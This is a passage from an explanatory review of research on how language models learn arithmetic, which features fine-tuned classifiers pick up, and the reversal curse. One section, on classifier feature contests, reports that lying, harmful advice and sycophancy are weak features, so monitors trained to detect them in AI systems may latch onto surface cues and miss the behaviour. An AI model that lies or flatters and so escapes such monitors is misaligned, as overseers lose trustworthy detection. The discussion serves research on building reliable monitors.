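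This kind of tracing gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the approximate copy does not reproduce the model perfectly.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same arithmetic neurons whether a problem is written in symbols, Python code or words. Their accuracy still depended on the format. The smallest model correctly answered 21.0 percent of multiplication problems written in symbols and 73.3 percent of those written in code.

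For problems that a model solved in one format but not another, the researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. They concluded that the formats share a mechanism but activate it differently. The copied activity came from late layers, where the answer was already largely available, so the experiment does not show what went wrong earlier.

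### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts mostly describe different levels of the same computation. The helix is a representation, and the partial rules describe how individual neurons respond to it. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle can activate for sums ending in 5, and one that reads the line or the period-100 circle can activate for a range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons using a linear term and waves with the helix's four periods. These approximations preserved roughly 75 percent of the performance achieved with the actual inputs.

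They disagree more about whether the whole process counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a larger collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark see a coherent method for addition, but accept that a model may use it alongside other methods. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

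### Why partial rules may come first

One possible explanation is that each partial rule reduces the loss by itself and so receives a gradient immediately, while an algorithm with several steps may reduce the loss very little until the steps work together. The studies of finished models do not test this hypothesis about training.

The worked example shows how much each rule could contribute. Suppose the model initially gives all 199 possible answers the same probability, and each rule perfectly excludes the answers it does not favor:

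| Rules available | Answers remaining | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 199 | 5.29 |
| Last digit only | 20 | 3.00 |
| Size only | 10 | 2.30 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The size rule reduces the loss by about 3.0 and the last-digit rule by about 2.3, whether or not the other is present. Even a single entry in the last-digit table helps. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 2 percent of sums and reduces the loss on each by 2.3, which lowers the average loss by about 0.05.

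In column addition, the carry reduces the loss more once the other steps are in place. For random numbers from 0 to 99, computing only whether the last digits produce a carry reduces the loss by about 0.2. If the model already computes the last digit of the answer and the sum of the tens digits, adding the carry reduces the loss by about 0.5.

A large possible reduction in loss does not guarantee a strong gradient, as the exclusive-or task showed. Knowing that one random number ends in 6 gives no information about the last digit of the sum, so the network must learn to combine both last digits. The sum's approximate size is easier to learn, because a larger value for either number makes a larger sum more likely. The explanation therefore predicts that networks learn the sum's approximate size before its last digit.

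Experiments on small transformers support this prediction. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add four numbers below 1,000 and write the answer digit by digit. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first. A network with 100 million parameters and a fine-tuned language model with a billion learned the digits in the same order. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also found that small transformers learned the leading digit of a sum before their overall performance suddenly improved.

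Zhao and colleagues proved that, for random inputs, a single input digit gives no information about the lower digits of the answer. It does give information about the answer digit in its own column once the carry out of that column is known. When they removed the thousands digit from the loss, the network's error rate on the other digits stayed near the 90 percent expected from guessing. In this task, learning one partial rule early seems to make later ones learnable, whereas the clue in the exclusive-or task hindered learning of the rule.

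Whether language models do arithmetic by summing partial rules may depend on the task. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that small transformers adding two five-digit numbers learned each digit independently.

Partial rules can also fail when a problem gets longer. A model that writes a sum from left to right must anticipate carries from columns it has not reached. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look only one column ahead. With two numbers, this leaves the carry ambiguous when the digits in the next column add up to exactly 9, which happens for 10 percent of random digit pairs. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be as high as 3, so the share of ambiguous cases rises to 30 percent.

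### Training that rewards the intermediate steps

If multi-step methods receive too little useful gradient, rewarding their intermediate steps should help. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* with a two-layer transformer that multiplied four-digit numbers.

The network, trained only on problems and answers, got about 81 percent of individual digits right but fewer than 1 percent of complete answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, but never learned the middle digits, which depend on many digit products and carries. The middle digits kept producing gradients, but their loss stopped falling. A 12-layer network did no better.

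The researchers then added a loss for predicting the running total in each column. For 12 × 34, the totals are:

- **Units:** 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8.
- **Tens:** 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1.
- **Hundreds:** 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the digit is 4.

With this extra loss, the two-layer network reached 99 percent accuracy. Another network of the same size reached 100 percent when its training examples initially included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed. This second network had learned to store and retrieve the products of digit pairs.

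These results support the idea that the algorithm lacked a useful gradient, since the same architecture could carry it out once training rewarded an intermediate quantity. They do not show that the early partial rules blocked the algorithm, because the network with the extra loss also learned the outer digits first. Scale may also help, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95 percent accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

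These findings concern small or older models, mostly answering in a single step. Current models can work through a problem at length and use other software, so the findings do not establish limits on what they can do in mathematics.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can encourage it to write out its steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models first trained on multiplication examples, only some of which showed the steps. Reinforcement learning then quickly improved the models' accuracy and made their responses longer, provided their answers were already somewhat correlated with the correct ones.

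*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B on addition. Probes could recover carries about equally well before and after the later stages, including reinforcement learning. But copying activity from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 test pairs, and a more flexible method succeeded at most 12.5 percent of the time. The final model's written working led to more correct answers than that of earlier versions, whichever version read it. There was no clear evidence that later training also replaced the model's internal partial rules with an algorithm.

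## Contests between text features in a fine-tuned classifier

The partial rules in arithmetic work together, but features can also compete. If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier meant to separate code from prose can get every label right by telling Spanish from English. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which feature it learned.

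In August 2026, researchers ran 1,326 contests of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the contest between language and code, the classifier learned the language. They wanted to predict such results from a single number for each feature, called its strength.

The researchers chose 37 features, each with two values. Some were surface marks, such as a planted word or a fixed closing sentence. Others concerned style, such as formal or casual wording, or content, such as whether a passage makes a false claim. The features form 666 pairs, and for 663 of them the researchers could produce passages with all four combinations of values. Each pair gave two contests, because the features can be correlated in either direction (Spanish code against English prose, or English code against Spanish prose).

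Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended values. A program added the purely mechanical features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so the topic did not reveal the label.

For each contest, the researchers compared three classifiers. They made the first by fine-tuning, or further training, all of a model's parameters until it answered "X" or "Y" correctly after each passage. The other two were linear probes. One used the model's activity averaged over the passage, and the other used its activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

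### One rating for each feature

If a classifier gives an answer probability p, the log-odds of that answer are log(p/(1 − p)). On passages where features A and B call for different answers, the researchers measured the log-odds of A's answer. They averaged the results over the two kinds of conflicting passage to get the outcome of the contest, D, and looked for strengths s that satisfy

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

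Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change any prediction.

A gap of 4 between two features gives the stronger one's answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98 percent. A gap of 1 gives only 73 percent. These figures are approximate because D is an average. For example, log-odds of 7 on Spanish prose and 1 on English code average 4, but they correspond to probabilities of 99.9 and 73 percent. The log-odds for the two kinds of passage usually differed by less than that, with a median difference of 1.3.

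The strengths also predict contests that nobody has run. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 5. To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result:

| | Fine-tuned classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in results explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct winner predicted | 92.4% | 96.5% |
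| A beats C when A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Differences in passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner little or no better than chance.

The ratings work less well when two features are about equally strong. Roughly 40 percent of fine-tuning runs on such pairs learned neither feature and gave the same answer to almost every passage. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. The ranking also did not carry over straightforwardly to a task with six correlated features instead of two.

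A human designed the experiments, but AI agents carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall account is correct at around 80 percent. They worry most about how the passages were generated.

In tests on four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation with the original strengths was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small model, although a flaw in the generated passages could affect every model.

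### Which features win

The strongest features included the language of a passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, so that "passage" becomes "p4554g3". Both change the text throughout. The weakest features included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) and an AI's references to itself.

This ranking is a problem for anyone training a classifier to monitor an AI system. Suppose every available example of sycophancy comes from a conversation with a user who wants validation. The classifier may learn to recognize such users and miss sycophancy toward anyone else.

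Making the weaker feature more blatant helped only in close contests. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, one test passage explained in a flat tone that clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic cause the tides, and every other sentence in it was also false. The fine-tuned classifier still classified it by tone, with log-odds of 5.6, a probability of more than 99 percent. On average, exaggerating the losing feature moved fine-tuned classifiers 3.7 points toward it, which reversed 58 percent of the near-ties but did not reverse any decisive results. It moved the probes by only 0.22 points and reversed one contest out of 663.

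The researchers repeated the safety-related contests on Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. All the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became more competitive.

The ranking also held when the researchers trained models to respond differently to two classes of text, for example cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other, instead of labeling them. In every clear-cut pair they tested, the feature that had won the labeling contest also determined the behavior. These tests used an earlier list of 21 features.

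### Why probes and fine-tuned classifiers differ

For the probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature is enough. Let m be the model's average activity over all passages, u the shift that goes with Spanish and v the shift that goes with code. If the shifts simply add up, the average activity for each kind of passage is:

- **Spanish code:** m + u + v
- **English prose:** m − u − v
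- **Spanish prose:** m + u − v
- **English code:** m − u + v

A probe trained on the first two kinds reads activity roughly along the line between their averages, which is the direction u + v. Relative to m, Spanish prose then scores

(u + v) · (u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

A positive score means that the probe follows the language. Each feature contributes the squared length of its shift, regardless of which feature it is compared with, so the score is the difference between two strengths. For example, shifts of length 3 and 1 give 9 − 1 = 8. Scale has the same effect here as in the two-number bird classifier. In the experiments, the size of a feature's shift predicted its strength for probes well, even for unusual features such as a planted string of random characters.

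The shift in average activity over a passage predicted the results of fine-tuning much less well. A single planted word hardly changes that average, but fine-tuned classifiers relied on such marks far more than their small shifts would suggest. This may be because fine-tuning teaches the model's attention heads to find the mark and carry it to the last position, where the model answers. Consistent with this, the shift at that position had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuned strength, compared with 0.63 for the shift averaged over the passage. However, the researchers could not establish the cause.

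By the same calculation, reversing the correlation should make no difference. If the classes are Spanish prose and English code, the probe projects onto u − v, and Spanish code scores (u − v) · (u + v), the same as before. Reversal rarely mattered for probes.

Reversing how two features were paired sometimes changed which one a fine-tuned classifier learned. The classifier learned mood when the confident passages were happy and the hedged ones sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversal also changed the result for sycophancy against parenthetical asides. Most of these cases involved features that were correlated in the model's activity, but some correlated pairs showed no such effect, and the researchers found no rule that separates them. Assigning each feature a fixed strength is therefore only an approximation for fine-tuning, though a good one for most pairs.

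### Earlier experiments on surface cues and grammar

The puzzle behind these contests goes back to 2019, when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected the models of three heuristics, each of which accepts a conclusion because of how its words relate to those of the first sentence. A widely used training set, MNLI, contained many more examples that supported these heuristics than examples that contradicted them:

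| The heuristic accepts a conclusion if it is | A case where this fails | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the first sentence | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the first sentence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

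McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the heuristics give the right answer for half of the sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, a language model from Google. Where the heuristics failed, the models were usually less than 10 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

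BERT very probably encoded the grammatical information it needed, because the same version did well on a test of subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the training data. Of the 261 training examples that contradicted the first heuristic, 133 had a negation only in the first sentence. A model could classify those correctly by using negation as a second shortcut, much as the bird classifiers memorized their exceptions.

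After training on an additional 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8 percent of the size of the original training set, BERT did very well on the test, but its new knowledge was incomplete. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that do not imply their conclusions but none that do. BERT then got all of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned that passive sentences never imply their conclusions.

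Later models did better without such training. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored between 61 and 100 percent on tests of the same three heuristics, depending on the test and the prompt, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as low as 9 percent.

Such improvements may arise partly because models trained on more text come to rely on different features. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained versions of it from scratch on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. In one task, the model could classify sentences by whether the main verb ended in "-ing" or by whether the sentence contained "the".

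Almost all of the versions could learn each feature on its own, though those trained on the least text struggled with two of the grammatical features. When the features competed, only the public version showed a consistent preference for grammar, and even it often followed the surface feature. The model therefore needed far more text to prefer grammatical features than to represent them.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training examples with disambiguating ones. The versions trained on a billion words switched to the grammatical feature when this share was between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent, and those trained on a million never fully switched. Among the surface features, the models readily relied on capitalization but showed little preference for sentence length.

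In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) looked for a measurement that would predict which feature a model uses. They called it extractability and based it on how quickly a classifier learns to recognize the feature, much as Marty and colleagues later did for the complexity of image features. For 20 pairs of features in a grammar task, they compared how extractable the intended feature was, relative to the shortcut, with the share of disambiguating examples the model needed to perform almost perfectly.

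Models needed fewer training examples that favored the intended feature over the shortcut when the intended feature was easier to extract. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to use it even without any such examples. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability was the cause.

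The same tendency appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if a feature was present in the prompt and negatively if it was absent. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. GPT-2 stopped following the shortcut once 5 percent of the training prompts contained it without a high rating. For an easier intended feature, 1 percent of such prompts was enough, while a much harder one required 50 percent.

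Lovering and colleagues compared the two features within each pair. The 2026 study goes further and predicts the results of new pairings from strengths fitted to other contests. It also suggests that a probe may not reveal which features a model will pick up in fine-tuning, since a feature can be strong for a probe and weak in fine-tuning, or the reverse. This does not contradict the 2021 correlations, because Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's parameters change when they measured extractability, so their measurement was closer to fine-tuning than to a probe on a frozen model.

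Warstadt and colleagues found that larger and more extensively trained models give more weight to abstract features, and the gain in harmfulness at 27 billion parameters may be another instance of this. But one comparison between two Qwen models cannot separate the effect of size from other differences in their training.

### Adding examples or naming the intended feature

In the 2026 contests, too, disambiguating examples moved classifiers toward the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of these examples rather than their share of the training set. The earlier language experiments could not separate these two factors because they kept the size of the training set fixed.

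The researchers also added a third combination of features to the training set, for instance Spanish prose labeled as prose, and tested the classifier on the fourth. It got the fourth combination right for 69 percent of the pairs. The method failed once the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1 in favor of the shortcut. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. When the shortcut was leetspeak, the extra examples had hardly any effect.

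Adding such examples requires knowing what the shortcut is. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen text classifiers for reliance on suspected cues. The method takes examples that contain a cue but lack the label that usually goes with it, and counts how often the classifier predicts that label anyway. If the classifier does so significantly more often than for examples without the cue, it probably relies on the cue.

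An easier remedy is to tell the model which feature matters. An earlier test of this idea, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), gave GPT-3 models a few labeled examples in the prompt, without further training. The models strongly favored sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation when labeling texts, so models do not always favor surface features. Instructions could shift the models toward a chosen feature, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

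In the 2026 study, the researchers compared a neutral prompt with prompts that named a feature, for example by giving an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier toward it in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the feature had been losing. Some of the strongest features had less influence when named, perhaps because they had little left to gain. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even for lying.

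The instruction hardly changed the output of the probe that averaged activity over the passage, although it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed every word. Naming a feature therefore seems to change which information the model uses for its answer but to leave its representation of the passage much the same. This is a reason to prefer a fine-tuned classifier to a probe for someone who cannot remove a correlation from the training data.

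Naming the shortcut in the training prompt can also reduce a model's reliance on it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using training data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high scores. This made the model less accurate on test reviews with the opposite correlation. The paper also trained models on the same reviews with an added instruction to give higher scores when a review mentioned ambiance. When tested without that instruction, the best version recovered most of the lost accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the higher scores, so training did less to build the shortcut into the model's parameters.

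## Which stored knowledge fine-tuning can build on

The features in those contests were properties of the passage itself, such as its language or tone. Language models also store facts about things a text merely mentions, and fine-tuning can draw on those facts. A model that learns something new about Paris might extend it to Munich because it already associates both cities with Europe.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) examines when this happens. They call a fact active if it supports this kind of generalization in a given task, and inert if the model can recall it but cannot build on it.

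### Building a new relation from an old one

The researchers took relations that models had learned in pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal name. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the new answer is "crab" for Paris and "zebra" for Tokyo. They fine-tuned a model on some of the places and tested it on the others. The training prompts described the animals as emblems in a novel and never mentioned continents. After learning "crab" for Paris, the model can reliably answer "crab" for Munich only by using what it already stores about the two cities.

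Each model saw every training fact 80 times, in four different wordings, and learned all of them perfectly. For each relation, Mehri and Schütze measured three quantities:

- **Recall** is the original model's accuracy on the original relation. For example, the model is right about Paris if "Europe" scores higher than any other continent after "Paris is located in".
- **Linear readability**, which they call pre-linearity, is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the continent from the original model's activity at the word "Paris". They tested the probe on places outside its training data and subtracted the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.
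- **Generalization** is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new relation, for places left out of fine-tuning and in a fifth wording.

They tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations. Within each model, they calculated how well the first two measures predicted generalization from one relation to the next:

| Predictor of generalization | Correlation (range over 11 models) |
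|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. Using animals as labels made no difference. On the smallest model, labels from 13 other categories gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93.

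### How a model can recall a fact without building on it

A simplified calculation shows how a model could recall every continent and still fail to generalize. Suppose that fine-tuning changes only the readout, which computes the score for "crab" as w · h, where h is the model's activity for a place. If the model gives "crab" probability p for Paris, a gradient step on Paris adds η(1 − p)h_Paris to w. The score of "crab" for Munich then changes by

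η(1 − p) h_Paris · h_Munich

Suppose the activity for every European city contains the same component, of length 1, and the activities for different cities are otherwise orthogonal. Then h_Paris · h_Munich is 1, while h_Paris · h_Tokyo is 0. Training on Paris raises the score of "crab" for Munich but doesn't change it for Tokyo.

In another model, each city might have its own pattern, at right angles to all the others. Later layers would store a continent separately for each pattern. That model could also recall every city's continent, but h_Paris · h_Munich would be 0, so training on Paris would not affect its answers about Munich. Real cases are less clear-cut, because Mehri and Schütze's fine-tuning changed all the parameters.

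The models' mistakes are also evidence for the structure that the probe reads. Each wrong animal corresponds to a wrong answer in the original relation, so answering "zebra" for Munich corresponds to answering "Asia." Mehri and Schütze examined 37,571 such errors and divided the credit equally when several explanations predicted the same wrong answer. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent after the researchers shuffled each model's errors among the subjects. The original model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. The probe's ranking matched individual errors better than the original model's did, but many errors remain unexplained.

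All of this evidence is correlational. Mehri and Schütze did not alter any representation, so some other property of a relation could make it both readable and easy to build on. The two measures are also similar by design, since the probe and the fine-tuned model learn from the same places and both must sort new places by their original answers. Much like the extractability measure of Lovering and colleagues, the probe is in effect a trial run of fine-tuning that takes little compute. A stronger test would make one relation more readable in an otherwise identical model and then fine-tune both versions.

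The probe also uses only the 16 directions in which activity for the training places varies most. A relation that the model encodes weakly can therefore count as unreadable, even if a more sensitive probe would find it. This fits the earlier evidence that the scale of a representation affects whether training uses it.

Knowledge in a model thus seems to come in degrees. A model may state a fact correctly when prompted but encode it in a form that training on a new task cannot easily use. Asking a model what it knows therefore only partly reveals what it will infer from new training data.

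### Features that the next word does not need

In the prompt "Paris is located in", the probe reads the activity at "Paris". This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so this activity cannot depend on the later request for a location. Knowing the continent does not help predict the next word, "is". Yet pretraining, which rewards only next-token prediction, often makes the continent readable at this point.

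Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain such features by splitting the gradient into three parts. For the activity at any one position and layer,

∇L = ∇L_direct + ∇L_pre-cached + ∇L_shared

The direct part passes through that activity to the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions, because later positions can retrieve information from earlier ones through attention. In "Paris is located in Europe", this part can train the model to compute the continent at "Paris", where it will be useful three words later. The shared part affects the activity without passing through it, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If a feature is useful at one position, the model may compute it at others as well.

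To test the explanation, Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers with one or both of the indirect routes blocked. They blocked pre-caching by cutting the gradient from each prediction to the activity at earlier positions, and sharing by using separate parameters for the first and second parts of a sequence. In one task, the first part was random, and the second part repeated whichever tokens had most often followed the letter A. Whether the previous token was an A is a feature that does not help predict the next token in the random part. Probes recovered this feature least well when both routes were blocked. Without pre-caching, the models could not learn the task, because one attention layer has to compute information that only a later layer can use.

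Probes can recover the state of the board from models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, but they do worse on squares that do not affect the next legal move. The same account explains this difference. Rofin and colleagues found that the direct gradient contributed to the representation of the relevant squares, while its effect on the irrelevant ones was indistinguishable from zero. Only the other two parts of the gradient supported the irrelevant squares, so the model learned them less robustly.

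On children's stories, small models trained without pre-caching had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models. Probes recovered parts of speech and other grammatical features about equally well from both, so simple grammar seems to come mostly from the direct gradient. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story.

Rofin and colleagues could not follow the training of a large model in this way, so they studied the finished version of Google's Gemma 2 2B and estimated how strongly each feature affected the next token relative to later ones. Features at both extremes of this measure often concerned code or other formal text.

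They did not study facts such as the continent of a city, but pre-caching is a plausible origin for these too. If so, relations that later words often depend on should be more readable at the subject's name than relations they rarely depend on. Nobody has yet connected the two studies by testing this.

### Learning from a prompt and learning by fine-tuning

Pretraining rewards features that help predict any of the words that might follow, while fine-tuning on a single task rewards only features that help produce that task's answers. A model can also learn a task from labeled examples in its prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged, so comparing the two methods can show what fine-tuning does to a representation.

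In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama3-8B a task using the same examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The model had to label pairs of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line they fell. With up to 200 examples per label, the two methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs.

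The internal activity differed much more. After fine-tuning, activity in the middle layers collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label, and most of the information about the particular numbers was lost. When the model learned from its prompt instead, its activity varied with the numbers in every layer. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters reduced the collapse somewhat. Freezing the last layer did not prevent it, so the cause was not confined to the readout. The collapse also deepened after accuracy stopped improving.

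Learning from the prompt was also biased. The model favored boundaries close to the one that separates pairs with a larger first number from pairs with a larger second number. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the two labels, the model used their order as a shortcut, without any gradient step. It ignored the numbers and gave every query the next label in the pattern, even when the prompt contained the correct label for that pair.

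Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize less well, but they did not test this by manipulating the representations. A clearer difference in generalization appears when the training examples are facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of invented celebrities, such as the statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", then tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could pick the right name from four when given the description.

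With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The training set also contained other celebrities whose names sometimes came last, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names, whatever the description. It had learned which names appear as answers, a simpler rule than matching each name to its description.

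The gap was smaller when the facts formed part of a larger body of knowledge. In an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, the model got some reversals right after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because it could also infer the answers from related facts. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by putting the training documents in the model's prompt, having it write out what followed from them, and adding the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often worked better than prompting. However, they tested only one model family, mostly on made-up words.

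Fine-tuning can generalize as well as prompting. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compares the two methods on artificial languages with exact rules. Fine-tuning did better on strings like those in training, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind.

### The reversal curse

The celebrity experiment is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that require going from B to A. "A dog is an animal" does not imply "an animal is a dog", so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) limits the term to cases where the original fact supports the reverse answer.

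Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trace the failure to the solutions that gradient descent prefers. A reduced version of their argument needs only one couple. Suppose a model stores how strongly each name in a question supports each name as the answer:

| | Answer "Alice" | Answer "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 0 | 1 |
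| Question about Bob | x | 0 |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets one entry in the table to 1. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on another entry, x, which this training example does not involve. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyze, gradient descent tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows are multiples of each other. The norm of this table is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is zero, so x stays at zero.

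Adding two statements that contain no new information, "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", turns the two zeros on the diagonal into ones. The nuclear norm is now about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the same preference for small solutions fills in the reverse link. As in modular arithmetic, a bias toward small solutions can favor either the narrow rule or the general one, depending on the rest of the training data.

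The remedy worked only partly in a pretrained model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost zero to about 50 percent, but only when they phrased the extra statements as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the original facts several times. The model also learned a shortcut from these statements: it copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. It did this almost every time within a few training steps, well before it learned any reversals, and never fully stopped. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent for single-token names and about 10 percent for three-token names.

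The successful phrasing gave the model practice producing "Alice" as an answer, which may be essential. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On the celebrity dataset, this raised one model's reversal accuracy from near zero to 86.4 percent. When the researchers never hid the celebrities' names, so the model never had to predict them, accuracy fell to zero.

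Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The models' activity for a fact was far from their activity for its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other, although a nonlinear connection remains possible. If so, the new training objective enabled recall in both directions by adding a second narrow association rather than by creating a single representation that works both ways.

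*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates the effect of word order from models' understanding of inverse relations, and attributes reversal failures to left-to-right training rather than to misunderstanding. When models saw other facts in both orders, the failures largely disappeared. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order, are less affected, but they still show reversal failures according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

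The remedies have not carried over easily to real facts either. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, studied parent-child pairs from the database Wikidata, in most of which the child is better known than the parent. Models rarely completed phrases such as "Susana Dosamantes's child is" correctly. Training with identity statements, or with words hidden in any order, left accuracy on such phrases below 3 percent.

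The same kinds of models could often pick the right answer from a list, though. For each parent, Seo and Lim placed 64 possible children's names in "…'s parent is" and measured how strongly each name led the model to predict that parent. The top-scoring child was correct for 87.9 percent of parents. Scoring the names in the requested direction, from parent to child, gave 73.4 percent, with a correction for how common each name is. When they trained a smaller model on the answers chosen by the child-to-parent scores, it answered 85.3 percent of the same questions correctly without a list.

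The better direction varied between facts. When the parent was the famous one, the models did better with sentences that began with the parent. Seo and Lim suggest that texts about a famous person tend to make that person the subject of the sentence, so the model is trained more often to go from the famous name to the obscure one.

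## Chat models that respond to the format of a question

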